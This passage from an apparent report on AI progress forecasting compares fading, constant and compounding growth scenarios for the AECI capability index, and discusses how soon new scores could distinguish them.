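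How much the estimate matters depends on the future growth rate. The table shows gains on AECI from October 2026, assuming that growth starts at 29 points a year and that the old rate was 15.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades: half the extra speed disappears each year | 25 | 45 | 63 |
| Holds: 29 points a year | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| Compounds: the rate doubles each year | 42 | 126 | 293 |

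*METR Time Horizons* expected the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 to fade. Cotra considers the opposite case and finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The bottom row's gain of 293 points would be almost 60 doublings of the time horizon by the usual rule of thumb, and no benchmark could check it. The row mainly shows how quickly compounding takes a forecast beyond what the index can measure.

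A year of new scores should be enough to detect compounding, which would put Anthropic's score 13 points above what a constant rate would give. Fading would be much harder to detect because it would lower the gain by only 4 points, about twice the likely error in comparing two scores.
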